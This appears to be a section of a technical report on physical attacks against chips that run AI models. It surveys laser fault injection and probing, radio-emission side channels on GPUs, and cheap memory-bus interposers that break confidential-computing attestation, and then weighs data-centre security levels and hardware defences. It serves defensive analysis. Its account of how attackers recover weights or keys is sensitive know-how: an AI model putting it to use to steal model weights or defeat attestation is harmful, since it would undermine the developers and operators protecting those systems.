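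These faults were real, but Breier and colleagues only simulated their effect on larger networks that recognise digits. In the simulation, an attacker who wanted to change most answers had to disturb at least half the neurons in a layer that used the sigmoid function, or three quarters in one that used ReLU. In the physical experiment, the researchers knew the program, and the chip sent them a signal just before each calculation they wanted to disturb. They recovered no weights. *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (2023) later reported that both lasers and electromagnetic pulses could make a 32-bit microcontroller skip instructions.

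Other researchers targeted the weights themselves. Microcontrollers usually store weights in flash memory, which retains data without power. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) used a laser to make a chosen bit read as 1 when a 32-bit microcontroller fetched data from flash, without changing the stored bit. No network was running in that test, but in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on a working digit classifier with 620 parameters. Changing five of its 4,960 bits cut its accuracy from 92% to 39%. The team knew the whole model and used simulations to choose the most damaging bits.

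This fault is useful for theft because it has no effect on a bit that is already 1. Hector and colleagues combined it with a method from cryptography called a safe-error attack. The attacker runs the network normally, runs it again with one bit forced to 1, and compares the outputs. If they differ, the bit must have been 0. If they are the same, the bit was probably 1, but the fault may have been too slight to affect the output, so the attacker tries other inputs. Inputs that the network classifies with low confidence work best because a small change is enough to shift its scores. In the simulated digit classifier, such an input revealed 64 times as many bits on average as one classified with very high confidence.

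Finding one bit can also let an attacker infer several others. Suppose the faults show that the first and seventh bits of a weight are 0, while faults on the five bits between them have no effect. Each of those five bits changes the weight by more than the seventh does, so if any of them were 0, forcing it to 1 should also have changed the output. All five are therefore very probably 1, which would make the weight 124 or 125. In the simulated photograph classifier, this reasoning raised the share of recovered bits from 47% to 80%.

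Hector and colleagues also tried the attack with a real laser, on the same small network that Dumont and colleagues had used. They recovered 90% of the top bits with 15 inputs. But they knew the entire model, and the chip signalled when it was loading the target weight. The larger results came from simulations, including an earlier one in which Dumont and colleagues recovered 91.9% of the top bits of a network with 109,000 parameters. They assumed that changing a top bit from 0 to 1 always has a visible effect.

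The method does not scale well. It requires a separate run, with a well-placed fault, for every bit and every input. For the small network, that was 15 × 4,960 = 74,400 runs. For the 100-billion-weight model, it would be at least 800 billion, or 100 billion for the top bits alone. Accelerators also hold their weights in HBM while they run, and these experiments do not show that a laser could cause such precise faults there. The attack also needs identical outputs every time an input is repeated. When Hector and colleagues added small random variations to the photograph classifier's calculations, an attacker would have needed at least a thousand runs per input to average them out. The variations lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

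An earlier paper, *SNIFF* (2020), proposed a way to recover exact weights using faults. According to Hector and colleagues, the method was tested in simulation and recovers only the last layer's weights, and the attacker must already know the weights of all the other layers.

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) lists physical fault attacks on neural networks up to this year. Every laser attack it lists targeted a microcontroller, and only the safe-error attack was meant to extract a model.

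Neither these studies nor the laser work on keys and configuration files recovered weights from a data-centre accelerator. The neural-network experiments did not use laser probing, the technique behind much of the work on keys, so they provide no direct evidence of how well probing would work on weights. Intelligence agencies don't publish their results, so one of them could have gone further without it appearing in the public record.

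### Radio emissions from GPUs and other accelerators

Researchers measuring radio emissions have attacked chips more like the ones that run large models. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from the GPUs on two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Boards like these go into products such as drones and smart cameras.

The attack uses the fact that a GPU adds up a neuron's inputs in steps,

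s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j x_j,

where x_j is an input, w_j its weight and s_j the running total. If the attacker knows the inputs and the previous total, only w_j is unknown. The attacker can then try every value and see which best explains the recorded emissions, much as Di Natale and colleagues did with a key in their simulation. But a key has only a few dozen parts, while a network has millions or billions of weights.

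Horvath and colleagues attacked EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters, which they filled with random values. They recovered 9,564 parameters from its first two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from its first layer on the Orin Nano. Recovering a single parameter could require up to 20 million recordings on the Jetson Nano and 3 million on the Orin Nano. They assumed that the attacker can open the device, has an identical one to practice on, and knows the network's layer structure and inputs. For 8-bit weights, the attacker also has to choose the inputs.

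Later layers were much harder on the Orin Nano because its GPU adds four products in one step. An attacker who can't isolate a single product has to guess four 8-bit weights together, which means 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations instead of 256. The team said that extracting the full model was beyond its own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. That model was thousands of times smaller than the 100-billion-weight example. The team did not test a data-centre GPU but expected one to be more expensive to attack. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

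*Kraken*, from March 2026, extended this work to Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that handle most of the arithmetic in large models. In the close-range experiment, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They needed about 100,000 recordings per weight on average, far fewer than the earlier attack required. A network uses each weight with many different inputs, so a single run leaks information about each weight several times. By combining three of these leaks, the researchers identified one weight after just over 10,000 recordings.

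The researchers simplified the task by setting some inputs to zero, so that the result depended on one weight at a time. This does not work on a language model because the model first converts text into fixed lists of numbers. The user can choose the words but can't set individual numbers to zero.

In a second experiment, the team ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 consumer graphics card and placed an antenna a metre away behind glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in each of three grids and tried to find the eighth. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one grid, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Information about the weights therefore reaches the antenna, but the team identified only one weight exactly. The researchers say that exploiting the effect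 is not yet practical and that extracting a full model remains a challenge even at close range.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the layer settings, such as the type and size of each layer, of networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator that draws about 2 watts. The networks included ResNet-50 and other real image classifiers, the largest of which have around 25 million weights. They worked one layer at a time, comparing each layer's emissions with those of layers they had run themselves. The attacker needs physical access to the device, knowledge of its software, and the ability to run other models on it and set the target's weights to zero.

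NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, a press release about the work, reports that the team recreated a stolen model "with 99.91% accuracy". This figure refers to the layer settings, not the weights. An attacker with only the settings still has to train the model, and training accounts for most of the cost of a frontier model.

Emissions can also expose a user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from the same Google chip. They suggest that easy access to edge devices allows attacks that would not be feasible in a data centre.

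The table summarises the main physical measurements and leaves out results from simulations.

| Study | Device | Model | What the researchers recovered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues, laser | 8-bit microcontroller | 348 random weights | No weights; wrong outputs | Known program, timing signal |
| Dumont and colleagues, laser | 32-bit microcontroller | 620 parameters | No weights; lower accuracy | Full knowledge of the model |
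| Hector and colleagues, laser | 32-bit microcontroller | 620 parameters | 90% of top bits | Full knowledge of the model, timing signal |
| Horvath and colleagues, radio | Two Jetson boards | Millions of parameters | 9,564 and 316 parameters | Known layer structure and inputs, practice board |
| *Kraken*, radio, close up | Jetson Orin Nano | Two-layer network | All 288 first-layer weights | Chosen inputs |
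| *Kraken*, radio, at a distance | RTX 4090 | About 1 billion weights | One weight exactly, out of three | Seven preceding weights known |
| Kurian and colleagues, radio | Edge TPU | Up to about 25 million weights | Layer settings | Own models on the device, known software |

These results show that weights can leak from a working GPU much as keys leak from other chips. But the largest GPU recovery in the table, 9,564 parameters, is about a ten-millionth of a model with 100 billion weights. The attack closest to a data-centre setting, which Kurian and colleagues list in their survey of earlier work, used radio emissions and traffic on the connections of an NVIDIA K40, an older server GPU. It recovered the networks' structure but not their weights.

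### The small keys that guard a large model

A model's size protects it only from attacks that recover weights piece by piece. When an attack copies memory in bulk, each extra gigabyte adds little difficulty. Kurian and colleagues' survey also includes one such attack, a cold boot attack that obtained weights from an Intel accelerator the size of a USB stick. Cold boot attacks read data that memory retains briefly after losing power.

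Encryption also gives a thief a much smaller target. A 256-bit key can protect a file of any length, and anyone with both the key and the encrypted file has the entire model, however many weights it has and however many accelerators share them when it runs. The results on keys therefore apply more directly to an AI system's keys than to its weights. These small keys include those used to decrypt stored models, to protect data on its way to an accelerator, and to prove an accelerator's identity.

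A thief who steals a key also needs the data it unlocks. Some keys are valid for only one session, and operators can replace others if they notice the theft. Designers can also protect a few hundred bits with measures that would be far too expensive for a terabyte of weights.

The laser experiments recovered keys from FPGAs and microcontrollers, not data-centre accelerators, so it is also uncertain how exposed an accelerator's keys are. That depends on where the chip stores each key, how long the key stays there in readable form, and what surrounds it. Manufacturers publish few of these details.

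## How does physical access in a data centre differ from access in a laboratory?

Every team that has published a laser reading of a chip had the chip in its own laboratory. Someone who wants the weights from an accelerator running in a guarded data centre starts with much less physical access to the chip.

| Condition | Published laser work | Running accelerator in a guarded data centre |
|---|---|---|
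| Possession | Researchers have the chip | Another organisation has it, in its own building |
| Time alone | Minutes to more than a week | Short visits, often under supervision |
| Exposed die | Bare silicon facing the microscope | Lid and cooler in the way |
| Power and cooling | Light workloads, or most of the chip off | Heavy load; HBM needs constant power |
| Clock and inputs | Researchers control what the attack requires | The operator controls the machine; customers choose only prompts |
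| Spare samples | Practice on the same chip or an identical one | Possible if the accelerator is on open sale |
| Detection | Nobody is looking | Guards, access logs and sensors |

### Why a running accelerator is harder to study

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for Security Level 5 requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secret material. The quickest published reading of a full-length key took less than 15 minutes, after seven hours of preparation. Scanning a masked key took at least 65 minutes, which is longer than either limit.

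To expose the die, an attacker has to remove the cooler, and an accelerator can't run at full load without it. Deric and colleagues' FPGA ran hot without its heat sink even when it was almost idle. Shutting the accelerator down first doesn't help, because the weights are lost soon after the power goes off. HBM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away unless the memory keeps refreshing it.

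Most targets in the laser experiments could be moved to a laboratory without losing the secret. A battery preserved the key that Lohrke and colleagues read in 2018. The FPGA in the 2017 attack reloaded its configuration file from a neighbouring chip at every start, so anyone with the circuit board also had the file. An accelerator, by contrast, receives its weights from elsewhere, so if a thief takes it to a laboratory, someone has to send it the weights again. With confidential computing, the owner can refuse to release the key that decrypts them.

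In a data centre, the operator controls restarts, the clock and the supply voltage. A customer can only send requests, and RAND recommends limiting how many a single set of credentials can make. An AI service keeps rereading its weights, as *CloakLM* described, so an observer would not have to trigger the repeated reads. But the observer would still need a timing reference to line them up, and the chip would be handling other people's requests at the same time.

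Spare samples are the easiest condition to meet outside the laboratory. Many accelerators are commercial products, so an attacker with enough money can buy some and practise in private. Chips that a company designs for its own data centres may be harder to get. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reports that AI companies increasingly develop their own chips. RAND warns against judging a state's abilities by the full cost of one attack. A state that has already paid for the equipment and the research can use them again for much less.

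Data centres rely on machines as well as guards to detect tampering. In a draft, Guo and Tomlinson describe a small service processor on each server's motherboard that reports temperature, power draw and fan speed, even if the operating system is down. These readings should reveal when someone removes a cooler or cuts the power. But Guo and Tomlinson also write that hardware in large AI data centres fails every day and sometimes every hour, so operators can't treat each outage as a break-in. The service processors also have known security holes.

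### When the attacker already has access

An attacker who works in the building, or owns it, avoids several of these obstacles. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

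People can also reach a machine without any authority over its data. RAND points out that a cleaning or maintenance job is enough if it gives someone access to the right room. It cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keystroke recorders. Those devices were small and quick to attach, but a laser microscope is large and slow to set up. An insider who gets past the guards still has to bring in the microscope and get through the chip's lid and cooler. There is no public case of an insider using a laser on a server.

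The company that hosts the hardware is in a much stronger position. When vendors say confidential computing protects against the host, they mean the host's software and administrators. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, explains that the design is meant to protect against whoever runs the software that manages the virtual machines, but assumes that whoever houses the hardware won't attack the silicon. In today's clouds, the same company typically does both.

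The owner of the weights can't check remotely whether this trust is justified. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), an attestation report gives no evidence that the machine is somewhere physical attacks are impossible. The paper argues that cloud providers have good reason not to attack their own data centres, because they would lose their reputation. This argument is reasonable for a large provider acting freely, but weaker if a government orders the provider to cooperate.

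Some hosts have no such reputation to lose. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes networks, most of them connected with cryptocurrencies, that accept any server with a valid attestation, wherever it is. Someone who runs such a server at home possesses the hardware, has unlimited time, controls restarts and faces no guards. To carry out a laser attack, they would only have to overcome the technical obstacles of opening the package, keeping the chip cool while it runs, and finding and reading the right signals.

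A customer who runs a model on its own premises is in a similar position. RAND lists this as one of five settings in which developers have to protect weights, alongside training, research, internal use and public services. The developer gives the customer a working copy of the model, so it has to rely mostly on encryption and access rules inside the machine instead of guards.

The government of the country where the hardware is located can also take control of the data centre. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, but says that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power to operate domestically. It recounts that during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centres nationwide and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. After such a seizure, the attackers no longer face guards or a time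 limit. They still don't automatically get readable weights, because the contents of HBM are lost if the machines lose power, and stored copies should be encrypted. However, soldiers may be able to force staff to keep the machines running or hand over keys.

Equipment in shipping or repair is outside the guarded building, but it is also switched off, so its HBM holds no weights. An attacker could still target anything the chip stores permanently, such as its identity key, or tamper with the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states and other attackers target servers and accelerators in the supply chain to install backdoors, and that high demand has left the supply chain poorly secured. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes a general NIST rule on inspecting components that have left an organisation's control, for example when their packaging has changed. Both the warning and the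 rule concern hidden modifications more than reading a chip with light.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Three attacks disclosed in 2025 showed how little money some physical attacks require. They targeted the main memory of servers with confidential computing. This memory sits in modules that plug into sockets on the motherboard, and in each attack the researchers inserted a small circuit board between a module and its socket.

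The processor encrypts everything it writes to this memory, but current designs do so deterministically. If it writes data P to address a with key K, the memory holds

C = E(K, a, P),

where E is the encryption function. The same data at the same address therefore always look the same. An eavesdropper can't read P but can recognise it when it comes back. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for coping with such attacks, calls this a major root cause of two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

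In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used this property to recover secret keys from current servers with DDR5 memory. To sign a message, the processor picks a new secret one-time number, splits it into pieces of *w* bits, and uses each piece to choose one of 2ʷ entries in a table. The researchers recorded what each entry looked like when encrypted, then watched which ones the processor fetched. Each match gave them another *w* bits of the one-time number. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the secret key from the signature, so a single signature was enough to recover an Intel key. They didn't have to average thousands of repeats, as in waveform probing, because a memory bus carries clear digital signals.

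The team built the tap for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. But a few minutes with an open server would not have been enough, because they also needed control of its operating system to steer chosen data to the one memory channel they could observe and control when the protected program ran.

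The most important key they recovered was one that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports, which are meant to prove that a machine is genuine. With it, the team could sign false reports that appeared to come from a genuine, fully updated machine. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, the front end of an AI chat service passed NVIDIA's check while running with no hardware protection.

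For model weights, this matters more than the leak from memory. An owner who relies on attestation could release the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and the thief would not need to open an accelerator package or own a laser. Chuang and colleagues broke the attestation check but did not steal a model this way.

The same researchers had already attacked older Intel servers with DDR4 memory in a study called WireTap. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, that attack also required physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the attestation key took at most 45 minutes.

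The third attack, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham and cost less than €50. Its circuit board behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. It worked against both Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace, and names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard.

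Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update, because the weakness is in the hardware.

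An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted these attacks because it changed the encryption with every write. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. According to Chuang and colleagues, the newer design was meant to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. NVIDIA faced a similar choice with HBM, where stronger protection would also have reduced speed.

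The attacks don't reach inside an accelerator package, which has no socket for such a circuit board. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a design for keeping users' data separate in AI services, still assumes that HBM resists common physical attack tools, and nothing in the three studies contradicts this. However, the attacks succeeded against encrypted memory, and HBM on the H100 is not encrypted. *CloakLM* describes Blackwell's HBM as unencrypted too, so an attacker who reached it would not have to break any encryption.

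The studies also give less reason to assume that a physical attack is expensive just because vendors leave it out of scope. Tapping a memory bus turned out to cost less than a hundredth of the earlier figure. Laser equipment is still far more expensive and takes more skill to use, but estimates of its cost could also fall once somebody has a reason to build a cheaper version.

Some services have responded by checking where a server is. *Proof of Cloud* proposes that the cloud provider sign evidence from a security chip in the server, which the customer then matches with the usual attestation report. This shows that the machine is in the provider's data centre, but it can't protect against the provider itself.

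### How RAND ranks attackers

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with more than thirty experts, sorts attackers' operations into five categories by capability, from those of amateurs to those of the most capable states. It defines a security level to match each category. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added physical protection |
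|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The usual security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, authorised entry only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent searches for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | More guards, detailed access logs, no devices near the machines |
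| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, regular inspection of equipment |

The top two levels differ mainly in the priority attackers give an operation. Institutions in the fourth category can run more than a hundred such operations a year, while the fifth covers the few that matter most to the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist.

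The RAND report lists 38 ways to steal weights, seven of which involve unauthorised physical access. One of the seven is breaking through the physical protections of a chip or security device. RAND calls this difficult but possible, and thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the expertise. RAND's examples of this attack include opening chips and laser fault injection, but not laser probing.

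RAND asked the experts to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical access, especially for the strongest attackers. Some thought the measures at SL3 would be enough to stop the most capable states, while others believed no system could seriously hinder them. The rating for breaking into protected hardware is therefore better evidence that experts take the possibility seriously than of how likely it is.

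According to the RAND report, many considered it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through side channels such as power use or radio emissions, because the weights are so large and the channels so slow. RAND still regards these channels as a real threat because they could reveal a key that decrypts the weights.

At SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing for weights in use, and nearly all the experts who raised the subject saw it as an important next step. The memory-bus attacks, which came a year later, show that confidential computing can't replace the guards and access rules at SL4, though it still blocks many software attacks. RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

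### Draft standards for AI data centres

Thiergart and colleagues turned SL5, RAND's highest security level, into draft requirements in March 2026. Their adversary has the staff and budget described earlier, as well as knowledge years ahead of published research, so a defence can't rely on nobody having published a laser attack on an accelerator. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that AI developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

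The draft places all machines with access to protected models in rooms built to the standards of US intelligence facilities. Inside these rooms, the machines that handle the weights form a separate group called a Weight Enclave. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a constant escort, and the site logs what they do. At each entrance, visitors pass through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following them in.

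These rules deny a single insider the unsupervised time that every laser experiment needed, since they could hardly open an accelerator while a colleague watches. But the second person has to be honest, and the draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough to ensure this or would need government help. The rules also offer little protection if the organisation that runs the site is the attacker, because it chooses both people.

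The draft therefore does not rely only on the building. It requires tamper protection everywhere an accelerator holds readable confidential data, not just in the small part of the chip that stores keys. This goes well beyond what vendors offer. It would cover the parts of the package that laser probing threatens, although the draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation's risk assessment. One response it mentions is for the chip to erase its sensitive data when it detects tampering.

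An AI developer can't add this kind of protection to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach accelerator makers who are still planning a new design, because hardware security features take years to develop. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether a company's certification of its own site is worth much compared with a government's.

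The draft's secure network has no connection to the outside world, which suits its main case, a developer that uses its models internally for research. The design is unsuitable for a model that answers customers over the internet or runs on a customer's premises, where an outsider may have more access to the hardware.

NIST published its draft SP 800-239 in July 2026 and accepted public comments until late September. Guo and Tomlinson wrote it as a first step towards security guidelines for AI data centres, which they say have no established standards yet. They compare these sites with scientific supercomputers, list the main threats and suggest basic remedies.

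Several of the threats in the draft involve people who already have access, including employees, contractors and administrators who could steal models. The draft also describes a "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and data-centre operators want to protect their machines from malicious code, but none fully controls the shared system.

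Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing as one safeguard, saying it keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data centre's operators. TEE.fail shows that this claim is too strong for operators who can open the server. The claim is also not quite accurate for a GPU like the H100, whose HBM is unencrypted.

The draft covers the computing environment, meaning how people and programs access, manage, process and store AI data. A separate NIST effort covers the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff. That effort would mostly be the place for rules on who may handle an accelerator, how long they may be alone with it and what happens when it is sent away for repair.

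## Which defences work against laser probing?

Guards and escorts can't protect weights from an attacker who runs the building, so part of the protection has to come from the hardware or its software. A defence can block or scatter the light, detect the attack, or make the observed signals useless. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on FPGAs and small test chips, but none has been publicly tested against laser probing on an AI accelerator.

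### Keeping the light out

A shield against laser probing has to sit on the back of the die. Many older protections assume that an attacker must first polish or cut the silicon. In 2017, Tajik and colleagues probed an FPGA without doing either, because its package left the back of the die exposed.

An opaque coating can block the laser, but Mosavirik and Tajik point out in *BackMon* that an attacker can remove a purely passive layer without consequences. Some later designs therefore let the chip check its own coating. Transistors emit a little light, the coating reflects it, and the chip measures how much comes back. *BackMon* describes such tamper-detecting designs as very effective but very costly, and the coatings require extra manufacturing steps.

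Another idea is to build microscopic pyramids into the chip to scatter the laser light, so that the reflection no longer follows the voltage at one point. The inventors reported that these nanopyramids take up no extra chip area and use no power. But according to *LaserEscape*, nobody had fabricated and tested any of the proposed defences against optical probing by 2024.

Buried backside metal, a winding metal line in the back of the die, has at least been built into a real chip. Researchers added one to a 130 nm cryptographic chip and reported that it increased the chip's size by only 0.0025%. It shielded the chip from laser faults and from attackers measuring its emissions. That is encouraging, but an accelerator is much larger and hotter, and anything covering its back has to let about 1,000 watts of heat through to the cooler.

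Parvin, Ahmadi-Pour and colleagues point out in *Lower the RISC* (2024) that special materials make chips more expensive to manufacture. They worked on processor cores that resist optical probing by design. One general approach is to store each bit next to its opposite, so that a blurred laser spot covers both and the total reflection stays the same. This is hard to get right. Ordinary memory cells already pair each bit with its opposite, and Krachenfels and colleagues could still read them.

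### Power wiring that happens to block the view

The shield most likely to reach AI accelerators is backside power delivery, which chip makers are developing for other reasons. In a conventional chip, power and signals share the metal layers on the front. Backside power delivery moves the power wiring to the back, which leaves more room for signals and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. Manufacturers thin the silicon until very little is left, then build dense metal wiring on it, so the transistors have metal on both sides.

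According to Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025), the metal used for backside power delivery blocks the infrared light that failure analysts have relied on to examine chips. Analysts are turning to X-rays, sound waves and heat measurements, which mainly reveal physical defects. Designers are also adding test access points and scan chains to show what the circuits are doing. These additions can expose data too, so makers will have to lock them against outsiders.

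Intel, TSMC and Samsung are all investing heavily in backside power delivery (Fan, 2026, *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm*). Intel is already shipping chips that use it, made in its 18A process. In November, TSMC was still targeting 2026 for its version, A16 (Sean, 2026, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*). TSMC's engineers presented A16 as a process for AI and high-performance computing. It is faster than the preceding process and up to 10% denser, according to a summary from the VLSI Symposium (2026).

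NVIDIA's Feynman, scheduled for 2028, is the AI accelerator most likely to use A16. heise's *Nvidia to become TSMC's first customer for A16 technology* reported that NVIDIA was considering A16. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* reported that the industry expected Feynman to use A16 and to stack chiplets. Both reports rely on Taiwanese media, and neither quotes a confirmation from NVIDIA. Rubin is too early to use A16, since it was already ramping up production while A16 was still in preparation.

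Nobody appears to have published a security test of backside power delivery. Failure analysts have trouble with chips that use it, even though they work with the same instruments as an attacker and also have the chip's design files. This is good evidence that it hinders laser probing. But equipment makers are developing new tools for these chips, and it is unclear how much an attacker could see with them.

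The protection would also be incomplete. The metal covers only dies made in such a process, and a package can contain other dies, including the HBM. There is no reason to expect the metal to stop the radio emissions that researchers used to recover weights from smaller GPUs. Accelerators already in data centres will not get this protection.

### Detecting the laser

Laser probing doesn't disturb the circuit's logic, but it warms the spot under the beam, and a sensor can detect this. The sensors in *LaserEscape* are small circuits whose delay changes under the laser. When they detect the laser, the FPGA reconfigures itself to move the sensitive circuit away from the beam. *LaserEscape* tested this defence against real probing attacks on a 28 nm FPGA. An AI accelerator could use similar sensors, but it couldn't move its circuits because they are fixed.

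Alioto and colleagues built their detector into a 28 nm test chip, which makes it the most advanced published defence of this kind. The detector uses leakage, the small current that flows through transistors even when they are off, and which rises exponentially with temperature. The chip briefly disconnects a block of logic from its power supply and measures how fast the remaining voltage drains away. If a laser is warming the block, the voltage drains faster.

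The protected logic acts as its own sensor, which saves space. The method needs 4.35% more area. The best earlier design needed 13.3 times as much extra area, which works out to about 58%. Alioto and colleagues reported insignificant extra power use and a performance loss measured in percentage points. The chips need no individual calibration after manufacture.

The reported margin between attack and normal operation, well above six standard deviations, is reassuring for a single device, but a data centre needs a larger one. If the alarm goes off at six standard deviations and the noise follows a bell curve, about one check in a billion gives a false alarm. With 100,000 accelerators each making one check a second, the operator would get a false alarm about every three hours. Setting the alarm at seven standard deviations would reduce that to about one every three months.

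Real chips also heat up in non-random ways, such as when a neighbouring circuit is busy. This heating undermined the delay sensors that Deric and colleagues tried on links between dies. Alioto and colleagues say their method copes with changes in temperature and supply voltage, but an accelerator under a changing AI workload would be a harder test than a 28 nm chip.

Chip designers can already buy detectors for laser faults. Thales' *LASER Pulse Detector* takes up about as much space as two and a half simple logic gates and responds to pulses too weak to flip a bit. It does not defend against probing, though, and may not respond to the longer wavelengths that probing generally uses.

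Other proposed sensors check for a stopped clock and a rippling supply voltage, both of which logic state imaging requires. But *Chypnosis* showed that such a sensor is useful only if the chip can still respond during the attack.

### Detecting an opened package

An attacker has to remove the cooler, and usually a lid, before a laser can reach an accelerator's silicon. Mosavirik and Tajik tested in 2024 whether a chip could detect this through its own power supply. The supply network's impedance depends on the chip, the package and their surroundings. The chip draws an extra current ΔI at a chosen frequency, measures the resulting change in voltage ΔV, and calculates

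|Z| ≈ |ΔV / ΔI|.

It repeats this at many frequencies and compares the result with a profile stored when the system was known to be intact. Tampering shows up most clearly where the network resonates. One important resonance is at

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the package and C the capacitance of the die.

The researchers used a 16 nm AMD chip on a commercial circuit board. They switched off the fan, then removed the fan, the heat sink and the heat spreader in turn. They took 110 measurements at each stage and repeated the experiment at four temperatures from −5 to 45 °C. At 25 °C, two sets of measurements on the untouched board differed by at most 2.12 milliohms. Every stage of tampering caused a larger difference at some frequencies.

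The method is attractive because it needs no external sensor and a scan takes only seconds. But Mosavirik and Tajik gave no rates for missed attacks or false alarms, and they tested one board. The differences also shrank at higher temperatures, which is a concern for accelerators. Activity in other chips on the same supply can disturb the reading, so the researchers suggest measuring while those chips are idle or accepting a less sensitive alarm. The first option would be difficult on an accelerator, because it shares its package with memory that is almost never idle during use.

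The chip must also be switched on to check itself. Mosavirik and Tajik argue that removing the cooler while the power is off and putting it back would still change the profile, because the glue and position would not be exactly the same, but they did not test this. They also expect the method to detect thinned silicon, but had no polishing machine to try it.

*ChipletQuake*, the related method for packages with several dies, has less evidence behind it than its results suggest. To imitate tampering with the interposer, Monfared and colleagues compared two circuit designs, one using 129 wires between dies and the other 133. They did not physically alter the interposer. They judged the difference with a standard statistic,

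t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the average of each set of readings, s its standard deviation and n the number of readings. They counted values above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a detection. With 1,000 readings in each set, the averages need to differ by only about a fifth of a standard deviation to reach that threshold.

This shows that the two designs can be distinguished over many readings, but not how often a single check would be right. Monfared and colleagues gave no detection or false-alarm rates. A laser aimed at a driver adds no wires and changes no circuits, so the method is better suited to finding altered hardware than to catching someone reading a chip with a laser.

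### Enclosures that destroy the secret

A sealed enclosure around the chip package can protect it. Mosavirik and Tajik list several research designs that monitor light passing through a surrounding layer, the electrical capacitance of an envelope, or radio signals inside a computer's case. Opening the enclosure changes the measurement. In some designs the chip derives its key from the envelope's physical properties, so damaging the envelope destroys the key even if the power is off.

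Commercial hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks and other organisations store important keys, already use similar ideas and can erase their contents when somebody opens them. But these modules protect small keys and produce little heat, whereas an enclosure around an accelerator would need openings for liquid cooling, power and very fast data connections. Mosavirik and Tajik consider enclosures costly because each needs a highly customised design.

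Erasing the weights would be quick. If Rubin could write to its memory as fast as it reads, it would overwrite all 288 gigabytes in

288 / 22,000 ≈ 0.013 seconds.

Erasing the small keys would take even less time. A false alarm would also do less harm than in a device that holds the only copy of a secret, because the operator could reload the weights from encrypted storage. Repairs are a bigger problem, because hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and each repair inside an enclosure would require breaking the seal and then confirming that the machine is sound.

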